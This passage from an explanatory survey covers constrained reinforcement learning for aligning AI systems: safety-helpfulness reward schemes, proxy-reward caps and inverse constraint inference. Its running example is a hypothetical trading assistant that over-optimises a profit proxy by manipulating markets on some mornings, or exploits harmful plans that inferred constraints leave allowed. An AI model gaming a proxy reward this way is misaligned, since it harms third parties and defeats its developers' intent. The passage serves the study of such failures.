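This method uses no constraint budget or Lagrange multiplier. An answer with a severe violation gets no reward, however helpful it is, but one with a mild violation can still get more reward than a compliant answer. For example, a fully helpful answer with a compliance score of 0.7 gets more reward than a fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6. Yuan and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as earlier work on the same trade-off. They describe Anthropic's training of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as similar in spirit to their own, because it favours answers that comply with policy and are more helpful.

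The method did well without a formal constraint. OpenAI compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse unsafe requests and one trained with the new reward. Human reviewers judged 90% of the second model's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures also tended to be less severe. But unlike a budget, the reward doesn't let developers set an acceptable rate of harm in advance.

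### Putting a cap on the proxy

Constraints can also limit over-optimisation directly. In 2023 Moskovitz and colleagues proposed capping each proxy reward at its "proxy point", the level beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, explains how to find that point with a single reward model. The researchers trained models to maximise the reward without a KL penalty and plotted the reward scores against those from a more trusted "gold" model. They repeated this several times and chose the most cautious result. They then trained a model to reach that level of reward while staying close to the base policy.

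To find the proxy point, a developer has to train some models past it and have a reliable way to tell that they passed it. A developer who can do neither can only guess where to set the cap.

With one proxy, the policy closest to the base policy at a given average reward has the same exponential form as the KL-penalised policy. Using a cap therefore means choosing a reward level instead of a penalty strength, which may be easier to interpret but does not produce better policies. For the trading assistant, the best cap is an average profit of about 2.03, and the true value is 1.83, as with the best KL penalty.

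A cap on average profit also does little to limit individual decisions. An assistant that manipulates on a third of mornings and takes the cautious plan on the rest has an average profit of 4 and a true value of about −29. Capping the profit credited to each plan at 4 works much better in this example, because manipulation then scores no higher than the aggressive plan. With this cap, the assistant approaches the 0.2-quantilizer as the KL penalty gets weaker, with a true value of 3.53.

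### Inferring constraints from demonstrations

If designers can't list the constraints, they may be able to infer them from the behaviour of people who obey them. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for constraints, rather than a reward, that explain the demonstrated behaviour. An agent can then pursue its own task within those constraints instead of copying everything the demonstrator did. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (2023) does this for control problems by searching for linear constraints under which the demonstrated behaviour would be close to optimal.

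A trader might choose the aggressive plan every morning, although manipulation would earn more. A rule may forbid manipulation, or the trader may dislike it enough to give up 6 in profit. Both explanations fit the records, but if the profit from manipulation rose to 50, a trader who only disliked it might start manipulating, while a trader bound by the rule would not.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that methods in this field generally avoid the ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known. They then look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the data. Most use a maximum-entropy model, in which a demonstrator chooses among the permitted options with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. If the reward is profit, the model gives the trader's choice these probabilities:

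| Forbidden plans | Probability of the aggressive plan |
|---|---|
| None | 0.25% |
| Manipulation | 84% |
| Manipulation and cautious | 88% |
| Manipulation, cautious and ordinary | 100% |

A ban on manipulation explains nearly all of the trader's behaviour. Banning harmless plans as well would improve the fit further, so a method that only maximised the fit would ban everything the trader never did. A method that also prefers the smallest set of constraints stops after banning manipulation.

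This approach can find prohibitions that the designers forgot. If the trader could have earned 9 by spreading rumours but didn't, that is strong evidence of a rule against it. But avoiding a harmful plan with a profit of 1 is almost no evidence of a rule, because a trader who cared only about profit would rarely choose that plan anyway. The smallest set of constraints would allow that plan, and an assistant might use it when the better plans stop being profitable.

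The demonstrators must also obey the rules. The firm's real traders manipulate on one morning in a thousand, and a strict ban assigns zero probability to any record that contains such a morning. A method that allows occasional violations could infer a limit on how often manipulation happens, but it would treat the traders' misconduct as acceptable up to that limit.
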